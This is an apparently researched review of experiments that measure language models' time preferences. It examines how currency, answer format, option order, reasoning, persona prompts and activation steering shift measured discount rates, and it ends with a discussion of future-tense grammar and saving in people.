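Both studies tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reversed its preference in all 100 of Bini and colleagues' runs but scored 0.15 on Malberg and colleagues' test, below the average. The tests differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results. Bini and colleagues took their choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow from a well-known review, and it is a standard example in the literature on time preference. A model may have learned how people answer that question without having a general tendency to reverse its preferences.

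Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' biases by adding a sentence that asked each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points, while a sentence about being an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about 4. Both figures are averages over 12 models and six questions about preferences, only one of which involves time, so the effect on the date reversal could be larger or absent. Expected utility also gives little guidance on how much to discount the future. A more elaborate prompt, which summarized the classic research on human biases and advised the model to avoid them, reduced the share of rational answers to three questions about risk by 29 points compared with the one-sentence instruction.

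### Dollars, yen and tokens

Changing the currency changes several things at once. Suppose a model has to choose between $100 today and $110 in a year, and then between the same sums in yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, these are ¥15,000 and ¥16,500, so the numbers are 150 times as large. Interest rates and inflation also differ. Japanese interest rates were close to zero for most of the 25 years to 2024, so a 10 percent return looks more generous in yen than in dollars. A question in yen also suggests that the person answering lives in Japan.

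A magnitude effect that depends on the numeral would make the model more patient in yen, but so would low Japanese interest rates, and so might an association between Japan and saving. If the model is more patient in yen, the experiment can't show which of these is the cause. The embedding account ties patience to the closeness between large amounts and words about the future. If the numeral "15,000" itself is close to those words, the yen question should get more patient answers even when the prompt states the exchange rate, the inflation rate and the respondent's country. Economists call it money illusion when people respond to the face value of money and neglect what it will buy.

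Some comparisons separate these influences better than others.

| Comparison | Numeral | Value of the sum | Inflation and interest | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 and ¥15,000 | changes | same | change | changes |
| $100 and 10,000 cents | changes | same | same | same |
| €100 for someone in Finland and in Italy | same | nearly the same | nearly the same | changes |
| US$100 and HK$780 | changes | same | nearly the same | changes |
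| 1000 dollars and 1000 kroner | same | changes | change | changes |
| 1000 dollars and 1000 tokens | same | unknown | tokens have none | tokens have none |

Only the comparison of dollars with cents isolates the effect of the numeral. The comparison between two euro countries is the only one that comes close to isolating the effect of the country. To isolate the effects of inflation and interest, a researcher can keep one currency and state different rates in the prompt.

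In Goli and Singh's estimates, GPT-4 looked more patient when amounts were in real currencies than when they were in tokens. Its δ was 1.188 (119 percent a year) in dollars and 1.287 (129 percent) in kroner, compared with 172 to 221 percent in tokens. Inflation can't explain the gap, because it gives people a reason to take dollars early and doesn't apply to tokens. Doubt about whether tokens will keep their value might explain it, since dollars will still be worth something in three years but a token may be worthless once the experiment ends.

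The small difference between kroner and dollars is harder to interpret. A krone is worth a small fraction of a dollar, so if the numerals stay the same, the kroner sums are worth less. A magnitude effect that depended on real value would raise the discount rate in kroner, as observed. If the sums are converted, the kroner numerals are larger, and a magnitude effect that depended on the numerals would lower the rate. Unless the prompt language also stays the same, a switch from English to Danish could explain the whole difference.

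A difference of 10 percentage points may also mean very little. With the interest rates that Goli and Singh used for tokens, noiseless choosers with a δ of 119, 129 and 183 percent would give identical answers to every question. The estimates differ only because the fitted model also uses the gradual rise in choices of the later option at lower interest rates, and how it uses that rise depends on the assumed form of the noise.

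In a 2026 study of willingness to pay, models gave similar results in Hong Kong and US dollars. Hong Kong pegs its dollar to the US dollar at about 7.8 to 1, which keeps interest rates in the two currencies close, so comparing them is a reasonable way to check whether the size of the number or the country affects the answers. The result is some reassurance that models can handle a change of unit, but it isn't evidence about discounting, because the study measured what models would pay for something rather than how long they would wait for money.

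### When a shift is a mistake

Some of these shifts are mistakes under any reading of the question. An option that pays £100 today and £0 in 25 weeks is the same as one that pays £100 today, and $100 is the same as 10,000 cents. A respondent that chooses differently depending on the description can't be acting on a preference about the money alone.

One sensible assumption can produce the magnitude effect, the sign effect and the date reversal. Suppose a patient person with a constant δ of 6 percent counts the bother of any payment after today as a $25 cost, because they have to remember the date and chase up the money or the bill.

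| Choice | Sooner option, valued today | Later option, valued today | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive $500 now or $550 in a year | $500 | $495 | take it now |
| Receive $5000 now or $5500 in a year | $5000 | $5165 | wait |
| Pay $500 now or $550 in a year | $500 | $542 | pay now |
| Receive $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 | $85 | take it today |
| Receive $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | about $75 | about $85 | wait the extra day |

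This person is more patient with large sums than with small ones, discounts gains more than losses and reverses their choice when both dates move later, even though their underlying preferences stay the same. A researcher who fits a discount rate to their answers will get a steep, unstable estimate, because the model has no term for the bother of a delayed payment. That bother, however large, can't explain the hidden-zero effect.

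A language model does not have to collect payments itself, but its answer could still reflect the trouble of collecting them if it is answering as a person would, or on a person's behalf. The second case is common in practice, and *EconEvals* (2025) builds it into its prompt, where the model chooses for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum later. A model in that role would be right to consider any trouble the user might have collecting $110 tomorrow. Stating in the prompt that both payments will arrive automatically in the same account would help test whether this drives the answers. If the shifts disappear, the model was probably allowing for collection difficulties that the original question left open.

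People's preferences may also shift because the calculation is difficult. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* presents evidence that hyperbolic discounting reflects mistakes people make because delayed payoffs are hard to evaluate. People whose choices look most hyperbolic also tend to contradict themselves more. If hyperbolic discounting in language models had the same cause, more capable models should show less of it.

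Bini and colleagues found the opposite for preferences in general. On the six questions about preferences, the large newer models gave rational answers about 23 percentage points less often than the older ones, and human-like answers about 27 points more often. On questions about beliefs, most of which have a correct answer that can be worked out by reasoning, the newer models gave rational answers about 41 points more often. Poor arithmetic can't easily explain the human-like preferences, because they became more common as the models' arithmetic improved. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but they didn't test this. Five of the six preference questions concern risk or uncertainty, and on the one about time, GPT-4 was perfectly consistent.

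*EconEvals* checks for mistakes more directly. In some trials, the prompt specifies an interest rate and the model has to choose according to it, so each question has a right answer. If a model fails these trials, it can't do the calculation, and its discount rate on the open questions means little. If it passes but its discount rate still changes with the size of the sums, it is more likely treating the small-sum and large-sum questions as different, as would a person who wanted to avoid $25 worth of bother.

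## Answer format, option order and reasoning before the choice

Whether a language model answers with a single digit or explains itself first, and which option is listed first, can strongly affect its measured time preferences. Neither should change whether someone prefers 1500 tokens in thirteen months to 1000 in one month. GPT-4 chose the later option more than twice as often when Goli and Singh had it explain itself before answering. For some newer models, an option's position in the list determines most of the answers.

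### An agreement written in advance

In their basic prompt, Goli and Singh tell the model to assume it is a survey participant paid in tokens, and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". The options come in the next message, so the model replies once before receiving them. GPT sometimes declined in this first reply, so they wrote that reply themselves.

A chat model doesn't store earlier messages, so the software sends it the whole conversation, including its own replies, with each new message. Researchers can edit those replies before sending them. In this study, they edited GPT's reply so that it accepted the role of participant and promised to choose one of the options. They then asked each question in a fresh conversation that began with the edited exchange.

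The resulting percentages are therefore conditional on agreement. Suppose that, without the edited history, GPT-4 would agree in 70 conversations out of 100 and refuse in 30. If it picks the later option 16 percent of the time after agreeing, the full result is about 11 later choices, 59 sooner choices and 30 refusals. Editing the history yields only the 16 percent. It also fixes the wording of the agreement, and the model might choose differently after another wording, such as "Sure, go ahead."

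The edit suits Goli and Singh's aim of testing whether GPT can stand in for survey respondents, since human surveys also cover only people who agree to take part. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know the model's own time preference. Unlike a person who declines a survey, a model that declines by saying it has no preferences may have no time preference to measure. But its refusal isn't strong evidence of that, because developers train chat models to make such disclaimers.

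### Digits, rows and forms

The shorter a model's answer, the more the estimate depends on each word. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the model answers a whole price list with one number, the row at which it switches. An error of one row in this format can triple the estimated yearly rate.

Bini and colleagues had models fill in a template that puts the choice before the explanation and the reasoning. A model writes from beginning to end, so neither can have influenced the choice.

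But the template covers two scenarios, and the model explains its choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow before it chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. If that explanation stressed having the money immediately, waiting may look better in the second scenario, where neither payment is immediate. This could have contributed to the preference reversals the team found, and swapping the two scenarios would be an easy way to check this.

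### Which option comes first

Goli and Singh list the sooner option first in half of their trials and second in the rest. *EconEvals* does the same over 20 repetitions of each question, and assigns a model an interest rate only if the model's answers are consistent enough.

Balancing the order stops it from favouring either option, but the order still affects the result. Suppose a model picks whatever comes first in a fraction b of trials, and in the rest takes the later option with probability p. With balanced order,

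share of later choices = b/2 + (1 − b) × p

If p is 10 percent and b is 40 percent, the observed share is 26 percent. The order effect pulls every share towards 50 percent, so an impatient respondent looks more patient and a patient respondent looks less patient.

It is better to report results for the two option orders separately, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues do for their choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The table gives the percentage of choices for the later option.

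| Model | Later option listed second | Later option listed first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 | 88 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92 | 100 | 96 |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly picked whichever option came second, so their averages, which suggest mild patience, are a bad measure of time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this pattern pure order bias, which slightly overstates it. If the formula is adapted to a model that favours the second position, both models follow position in 77 percent of trials. In the remaining trials, Haiku always takes the later sum and Sonnet takes it about three times in four, so there may be some preference for the later sum.

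Other models favour the first option. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from models' choices how much they would pay for particular features. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B favoured it less strongly, and GPT-4o barely favoured it. Because the direction and size of the effect vary between models, no standard correction will work.

An order effect can also be mistaken for a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* gives models a choice between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, and most of them strongly avoid the unknown odds. Olmo3-7B Instruct did not seem to avoid them, but closer analysis showed that its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

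Labels seem to matter less. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' test, changing a) and b) to x) and y) made little difference for most models. In Goli and Singh's prompts, the first option is always numbered (1), so a bias towards the first position would look the same as a bias towards the digit 1. Starting the list with (2) would separate the two biases.

### A deadline that only one option can meet

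Option order had its largest effect when Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a deadline to the investment question. They told the model to select the option with the greatest benefit for a given time horizon, such as two years, when only the $20,000 would have arrived. They varied the deadline, the size of the later sum, the labels, the order and the wording of the scenario, which made 960 prompts for each of 30 models. They scored the answers for deadlines of one, two and five years, counting the choice of the $20,000 as coherent.

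Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B without a reasoning mode, almost always chose whichever option came first, and the size of the later sum hardly mattered. It chose the impossible option 47, 50 and 53 percent of the time at the three deadlines, which is close to what random choice would produce. But a model choosing at random would also choose the same option in both orders about half the time, and this model did so in only 6, 0 and 6 percent of pairs.

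Without a deadline, the same model gave matching answers in both option orders 92 percent of the time. A model that answers consistently across orders on an easy question may still be affected by order on a harder one.

The original Qwen3-4B, answering without its reasoning mode, made a different error. It chose the impossible option 55 percent of the time with a one-year deadline and 92 percent with a five-year deadline, as if a longer deadline were a hint to think long-term. Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, scored 95 to 100 percent.

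These scores measure competence with deadlines. If only benefits within two years count, $500,000 in ten years is worth nothing, so everyone should take the $20,000, whether their yearly discount rate (δ) is 2 percent or 200 percent. Neither a right nor a wrong answer shows how patient the chooser is.

Over all 960 prompts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later sum 59 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 39 percent, which makes the Qwen model look far more patient. On the prompts without a deadline, the two models are almost equal, at 96 and 94 percent. Most of the overall gap comes from the Qwen model choosing money that arrives after the deadline.

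Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models pass by using a rule of thumb. These models almost never choose the later sum when the deadline is under ten years, and nearly always choose it at ten. But the later sum arrives in ten years, so a model that compared the dates would show the same jump. When the deadline is 20 or 50 years, the smaller Claude models choose according to the order of the options. Both sums arrive before those deadlines, however, so this doesn't show that the models fail to compare dates when the deadline is shorter. A better test would move the later payment to three years and set a deadline of five. A model that compares dates could then choose the later, larger sum, while one that treats anything under ten years as short-term would still take the $20,000.

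### Letting the model reason first

In the second version of their experiment, Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision. They changed the agreement sentence to match, then asked for just (1) or (2) in a separate message after the explanation. The share of later choices rose from 16 to 34.5 percent. The fitted discount rate δ fell from about 1.7–2.2 (170 to 220 percent a year) to about 1.2–1.5, which is still higher than in any of the human studies that Goli and Singh cite. For a one-year wait, the amount worth as much as 1000 tokens fell from roughly 2,700–3,200 tokens to 2,200–2,500. The ranking of languages by patience also changed.

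The fitted δ describes these answers badly. Without noise, a chooser with the pooled rate would wait only for the 200 percent offers, which were one question in seven, but GPT-4 chose the later option on more than one in three. At least a fifth of all its answers therefore accepted interest of 100 percent or less. This is partly because some languages had their own rates below 100 percent, and the fitted model treats the rest as noise.

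GPT-4's choices also responded more strongly to the interest rate after reasoning. That could lower δ even if delay mattered as much as before, so part of the apparent gain in patience may only reflect better use of the numbers.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B. For each of Kirby's 27 items, Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the later amount at which the model would wait. When it answered in one word, it switched to waiting on 26 items. When it wrote a short explanation first, it switched on only ten, and on the other 17 it still took the money today even when the later amount was 20 times as large. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its explanation was that immediate access is useful. When the later amount was $85, its explanation also mentioned inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days.

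The paper also describes the larger Qwen3-8B as more patient after reasoning, but the evidence is weaker. It comes mainly from prompts that asked the model to play a heroin patient in treatment. In that role, the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items when it reasoned first. Its questionnaire rate without reasoning implies roughly 15 to 18. The model explained its choices in terms of self-control and recovery.

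Without that role, the number of items with a switch rose from eight to twelve. A switch can be missing because the model refuses to wait for any amount or because it waits even when waiting brings nothing extra, so this increase doesn't show that the model became more patient. Its one-word answers to the questionnaire imply that it waited on about 18 of the original items, so many of the switches were probably missing for the second reason. In the patient role, it once chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, saying this might help with impulse control.

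### A considered preference or a push

Reasoning may let the model work out what it prefers, whereas a bare answer may be a snap judgement. Alternatively, the reasoning may be extra text that shifts the answer in one direction or the other. Goli and Singh lean towards the second view when they compare reasoning to priming, and they cite experiments in which introspection changed people's choices too. Because reasoning may itself change the choice, it is risky to compare GPT-4's rates after reasoning with those of people who simply picked an option.

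In a sense, reasoning always affects the answer, because a model's next word depends on all the text before it. The important questions are whether the model makes the same choice each time it reasons about an offer, and whether its reasons depend on the offer's terms.

*Sparks of Rationality* has some evidence for the first reading. Models with reasoning switched on came closer to satisfying basic requirements of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Goli and Singh also sorted GPT-4's explanations by topic and found that they changed with the offer, with more about risk as the delay grew and less about other investments as the interest rate rose. But GPT-4 could produce suitable reasons for each offer without those reasons determining its choice.

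The second reading fits Qwen3-4B better, because the model gave nearly the same justification whatever the amount. *Sparks of Rationality* also found that reasoning could make models more susceptible to an emotion suggested in the prompt, because their reasoning led them to a choice that matched the emotion.

Sometimes the model's answer contradicted its reasoning. In the heroin-patient role, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. When the larger sum was $924, its reasoning favored taking the $47, and it did. When the sum rose to $925, it produced almost the same reasoning but chose to wait.

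An experiment on a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, suggests a way to measure the influence of reasoning. These models can fill in a reply out of order, so they sometimes settle on an answer before writing the reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) delayed the answer in three such models and, as a control, delayed a piece of the reasoning instead. Delaying the answer changed the selected option on 7 to 25 percent of questions, depending on the model, while the control changed it on 1 to 6 percent. Most of the changes caused by delaying the answer were from wrong to right.

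Those questions had correct answers, but an open choice between payments has none unless the prompt states an interest rate, as *EconEvals* does. Researchers could offer a model 1000 tokens now or 1500 in a year, once with a stated rate of 5 percent and once with 300 percent, and compare its bare answers with its reasoned ones. If reasoning helps the model weigh the terms, it should choose the later payment more often at 5 percent and less often at 300 percent. If reasoning only makes the model more patient, it should choose the later payment more often at both rates.

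That would show whether reasoning improves the calculation, but a model can calculate well without having a preference of its own. For open questions, researchers could have the model start with the reasons for waiting in half the trials and with the reasons for taking the money in the other half. If the model has a considered preference, its δ should be similar under both orders. If δ were 60 percent with one order and 250 percent with the other, it would be hard to claim that the reasoning had uncovered a preference.

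## Persona and role instructions

A persona instruction is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model who to be or what attitude to take, such as "you are a finance minister". It can change a model's measured patience a lot, hardly at all, or in the opposite direction to what researchers expect. Measurements made without one are also hard to find.

### A price list under different instructions

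In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues gave their eight-question price list, with amounts in cents, to twelve models, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Each model's answer was the question at which it switched to the later 20 cents.

An instruction came before the list. Some instructions told the model to forget that it was an AI and be a human being, to act as an AI assistant, or to be a man or a woman. Others placed it in Iran, the USA or Europe, made it a finance minister, or had it live through a national disaster. One told it to be future-oriented, and another told it to be present-oriented. The disaster instruction also told the model to forget that it was an AI, so its effect is best judged against the plain human instruction.

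The team converted each answer into a discount factor, the fraction of the later payment that is worth as much three weeks earlier. A model that treats 19 cents in one week as equal to 20 cents in four weeks has a factor of 19/20, or 0.95, and a higher factor means more patience. They then defined

manipulability = average factor when told to be future-oriented − average factor when told to be present-oriented

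and gave its maximum as 0.95 − 0.62 = 0.33. The 0.95 corresponds to a switch at the second question. The 0.62 is slightly below 13/20, the ratio in the last question, so it presumably stands for a model that never wants to wait. A model that switches at 19 cents under one instruction and at 15 cents under the other scores 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came near the maximum. Both reason before they answer, and the other models from the same two companies did not respond this way. GPT-4o sometimes discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models were patient when given the role of finance minister but favoured the earlier money in the disaster scenario. No model responded to location.

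DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini were also future-oriented when told to act as an AI. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models have internalized a future orientation for themselves as AI decision makers. But "act as an AI" assigns a role, just as the other persona prompts do, and the models' answers may simply fit that role. Many stories portray machines as patient and calculating, and an AI assistant has no living expenses that would give it a reason to prefer money sooner.

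"Future-oriented" also means little on this list, because a very patient respondent and a fairly impatient one give the same answer. Anyone with a yearly discount rate (δ) below about 140 percent should switch at the second question.

### Weak evidence for weak effects

Models that behave very differently can all have a manipulability near zero. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same question, and the average of such answers does not necessarily change when the instruction does.

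Random variation could also explain why GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction. If a model picked one of the eight questions at random 50 times under each instruction, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.02, and half the time the difference would be in the wrong direction. Fifty is realistic because the team made 464 to 676 requests per model, or roughly 40 to 55 per instruction if spread evenly. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The abstract mentions a comparison with human decision makers, but the paper gives no human results.

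The small stakes are another problem. Waiting three weeks earns at most seven cents, and a realistic person in Tehran or Chicago might not bother. It's even harder to say what a finance minister would do for one cent. The experiment also used only one question format and one wording for each instruction, so it can't show whether the results would hold for larger sums or a differently phrased persona. The phrasing may matter, since *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers change with the wording of a demographic persona.

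Models do use location in other tasks. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by telling them which of 193 countries a user lived in and offering the user $1 to $25 to accept a 60-minute delay to an appointment. For each country, the paper estimated the offer at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". Across the models, this averaged $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. GLM-5.2 switched at about $6.30 for European countries and $1.10 for African ones.

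This doesn't overturn the price-list result, because He and colleagues varied the user's country, kept the model's own role the same, and measured the price of an hour, which depends on wages. For GLM-5.2, average income explained 84 percent of the variation between countries, while a patience score from human surveys explained 28 percent. So the models had learned something about where people live, but mostly how much they earn, which is of little use in deciding whether to wait for a few cents.

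### Playing a heroin patient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues told two Qwen3 models to be a 36-year-old who has used heroin regularly for about eight years, has a high school education and attends an outpatient treatment programme. They matched the persona to the heroin users in Kirby, Petry and Bickel's original study so that they could compare it with real people. The table shows the hyperbolic parameter (k) from the questionnaire and the median k from the search for each item's flip point. Both are for one-word answers without reasoning.

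| Respondent and method | k, comparison | k, heroin user | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, flip points | 0.018 | 0.033 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, flip points | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

On the questionnaire, the persona raised k by nearly as much as the human groups differ, but the scale is so coarse that a factor of 1.6 amounts to only one or two changed answers out of 27. Between two and four of each model's answers were inconsistent with its own fitted k, so the persona effect is no bigger than the inconsistency in the data. The levels of k were also wrong, as Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin patient was still about three times as patient as the people in Kirby's comparison group.

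The flip points make the result look even less reliable. The persona again made Qwen3-4B less patient, but Qwen3-8B's median k fell sharply, which suggests more patience. That fall is uncertain, because the two medians come from only eight and nine items, and the two sets of items may differ.

When the models reasoned before answering in this role, Qwen3-8B was mostly patient, but Qwen3-4B refused to wait on 24 of the 27 items even for 20 times the money. For example, it chose $20 today over $400 in a week. On one item where Qwen3-8B took the immediate money, its explanation mentioned both buying drugs and avoiding a relapse.

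The heroin prompt differs from the comparison prompt in more than heroin use. It describes someone in treatment, and text about recovery often praises self-control, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues think explains Qwen3-8B's patience. The comparison prompt also describes an adult with "a stable job and average finances", while the heroin prompt mentions neither a job nor savings. A model could become less patient because it infers that the person in treatment is short of money. To help separate these influences, researchers could give both characters the same job and finances, and run the heroin prompt with and without the treatment programme.

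### Waiting for a marshmallow

Personas had much larger effects in a game modelled on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran the game 19,200 times with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of 20 simulated minutes, the model had to answer "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earned one point, and waiting to the end earned two. The prompt could tell the model it was a child, an adult or a senior, and that it craved sweets, liked them or was neutral about them.

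The model waited to the end in 76 percent of runs. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high for the child as for the adult, and 7.5 times as high for the senior as for the adult. For example, if the adult character had a 0.1 percent chance of eating in each minute, the child character would have a chance of about 6 percent, and about 98 percent of adults but only 28 percent of children would hold out for 20 minutes. Liking sweets instead of craving them cut the odds of eating by 72 percent, and being neutral about them cut the odds by 97 percent. When the prompt gave neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, the model waited to the end in nearly every run.

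Manakina and colleagues had the model reflect on its persona every simulated minute before it chose, which probably made these effects bigger than a single sentence at the top of a questionnaire would have. The model also doesn't actually wait, since the prompt just announces that another minute has passed, so the results are better evidence of how the model portrays a child than of how it values delay. They also come from one model and one pair of rewards, and don't yield a discount rate.

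### No prompt without a role

It is hard to find a prompt without a persona to use as a baseline for a model's own patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' "default" condition told the Qwen3 models to be the 35-year-old with the stable job, so the questionnaire rates of 0.0025 and 0.0016 are rates for that character.

Goli and Singh's instruction to assume the role of a survey participant is also a persona. It gives no age or nationality, but it implies a person who wants the payment. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) classifies a similar instruction, to take part in a psychology experiment as a human participant, as role-play. More detailed versions of that instruction add the participant's age, gender and education, and then a life story.

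Even when the prompt doesn't specify who is choosing, a model has to produce an answer that fits some chooser. Developers train chat models to answer as an assistant, which is itself a character with a typical way of talking about money. After running their task, Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models how they had arrived at their answers. DeepSeek's explanation was that it had simulated a likely human response, and Qwen3's was similar. These explanations were written after the choice, so they are poor evidence of what produced it, but they do show that a model asked what "you" would choose may give an answer that isn't about itself.

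Leaving out a character's preference can also give different results from describing the character as neutral. In the marshmallow game, the odds of eating were about six times as high when the prompt said nothing about sweets as when it said the character was neutral about them. Either prompt could be defended as a baseline.

Every discount rate is measured with the model in some role, so reporting rates for several plain prompts is more informative than reporting one. The prompts could cast the model as an assistant, a survey participant and an adviser to a user. The choice of role hardly matters for a model if δ is near 60 percent under all of them, but if the rates range from 20 to 300 percent, there is little reason to treat any one of them as the model's own rate.

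### Obeying, imitating and changing

A model that chooses the later payment after a change in the prompt may simply be following instructions. On Mazyaki and colleagues' list, "be future-oriented" is almost an instruction to choose the later payment, and an impatient person could follow it and remain impatient. Manipulability therefore measures whether a model can connect an instruction with the right end of a price list. This is useful to know about an assistant, but it is little guide to what the model would choose without the instruction. However, Ross and colleagues, who studied time discounting along with attitudes to risk and fairness, found that prompting changed the models' behaviour in some cases but not reliably.

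Imitation requires more from the model. The heroin persona doesn't mention patience, so the model has to infer it from what it has learned about heroin users. When the two Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, one gave the character an urgent need for cash and the other a resolve to practise self-control. Even a perfect imitation would give the character's discount rate, not the model's own. It would show that the model can reproduce heroin users' choices, which is what researchers want when they use models in place of survey respondents.

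A model's own preference changes only if it chooses differently when the request and the role stay the same. Mráz and Shenk (2026) come closest to producing such a change in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, for short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions on subjects such as planning a project. They then subtracted the average for one kind of answer from the average for the other, which gave a direction that separates the two. They added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered a new question about whether the user should take a sum of money now or a larger one later.

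Without any change, the model was indifferent between an immediate sum and a later one 2.67 times as large, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. The strongest push towards the long term lowered this ratio to 1.12, and the strongest push the other way raised it to 8.34. Pushes of the same size in random directions had smaller effects that didn't consistently favour either option, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the shift.

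The words of the prompt stayed the same, so neither a new instruction nor a newly described person can explain the shift. Even so, the model's preference may not have changed. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, and their direction may also encode those qualities. Adding it might make the model imitate a more prudent adviser. The effect also lasts only while the software keeps adding the direction, and because the question asks what the user should do, only the model's advice may have changed.

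## Future-tense grammar and patience in people

Goli and Singh asked their questions in 22 languages partly to see whether GPT's answers follow a pattern that the economist Keith Chen had reported in people. In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), Chen found that people save more and live more healthily if their language lets them talk about the future in the present tense. He argued that the grammar itself makes them more patient. Other researchers have since questioned both the size of the correlation and his explanation for it.

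### Two kinds of grammar

A German speaker can forecast rain with "Morgen regnet es", literally "tomorrow it rains", but an English speaker has to say something like "it will rain tomorrow". Linguists call the way a language refers to future events its future time reference (FTR). German is a weak-FTR language because it allows the present tense for future events, while English is a strong-FTR language because it usually requires a future marker.

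The classification comes from EUROTYP, a survey of European languages. Chen's slides, *The Impact of Language on Economic Behavior*, show one of its tests. Translators received the sentence "If the boy GET the money, he BUY a present for the girl", with the verbs uninflected, and chose the tenses. English requires "he will buy", while German can use the present tense, "kauft er". Chen also lists Finnish, Chinese and Japanese as weak-FTR languages, and Greek, Italian and Russian as strong-FTR languages.

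Sorting languages into two categories is crude. English speakers use the present tense for schedules, as in "the term begins next week", so the classification is based on how a language marks predictions, such as weather forecasts. Some linguists deny that English has an obligatory future marker.

Chen proposed two ways in which grammar could affect patience. One is that having to mark future events grammatically makes them feel further away. For someone with a yearly discount rate of 100 percent, 1000 tokens due in two years are worth 250 today, but only 177 if two years feel like two and a half.

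The other explanation is that marking the future makes people think more precisely about when things will happen. Discount curves are steep at first and flatten later, so a reward gains more value by arriving a year early than it loses by arriving a year late. Suppose a weak-FTR speaker thinks the 1000 tokens are equally likely to come in one year or three. With the same δ, they are worth 500 after one year and 125 after three, an average of about 312. Someone who expects them in exactly two years values them at 250. The weak-FTR speaker therefore looks more patient, although both people have the same discount rate.

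### Savings, health and neighbours

Chen's savings data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries what language they speak at home and whether their family saved money in the past year. Weak-FTR speakers were 31 percent more likely to save in a given year and had saved 39 percent more by retirement, according to PaymentsJournal's *does language affect consumers saving habits*. They also smoked less, were less often obese and were more likely to practise safe sex. *Language and economic behaviour* (Robertson, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) adds that weak-FTR speakers had a stronger grip and exercised more.

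Countries differ in wages, pensions and much else, so Chen also compared similar people within the same country. He grouped respondents by country, survey year, income, education and other characteristics, then checked whether the weak-FTR speakers in each group saved more. For example, a group could include a Dutch-speaking Belgian and a French-speaking Belgian with the same income and schooling. This comparison requires countries with speakers of both types. PaymentsJournal lists nine, including Belgium, Switzerland, Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore.

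Matching can't remove differences that the survey didn't record, such as what parents teach their children about money. The survey did include a question about whether people consider thrift important, and the link between grammar and saving was no weaker when Chen controlled for the answers. This counts against the simplest cultural explanation, but one survey question is a poor measure of upbringing.

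Other researchers have compared neighbours who speak different languages. Robertson and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which German-speaking households saved more, smoked less and used less credit than French-speaking ones. *Endogenous language use and patience* (Keller, Kiss and Szakál, 2024) describes a study by Sutter and colleagues in a city where some schoolchildren speak German and others Italian. The German speakers were more willing to wait for a larger reward, even after the researchers controlled for IQ, attitudes to risk and family background. In both places the two groups share laws and a currency, but they may differ in family habits and the media they follow.

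### Related languages are not separate cases

The main statistical objection is that languages are not independent cases. German and Dutch descend from a common ancestor, and their speakers may have inherited both their grammar and their attitude to money from the same community. Suppose one ancient community happened to be thrifty and to have a weak-FTR language, while another was less thrifty and had a strong-FTR language. If each language later split into five, all ten would fit Chen's hypothesis, but they would amount to a single comparison between two communities, which had an even chance of coming out this way. Neighbours also borrow words and customs from each other, which can produce a similarly misleading correlation.

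Chen himself helped test this objection. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (Roberts, Winters and Chen, 2015) used a regression that allowed each country, language family and linguistic area to have its own savings rate and its own effect of grammar on saving. If a few families happen to combine thrift with weak FTR, this model attributes the pattern to those families instead of to grammar in general.

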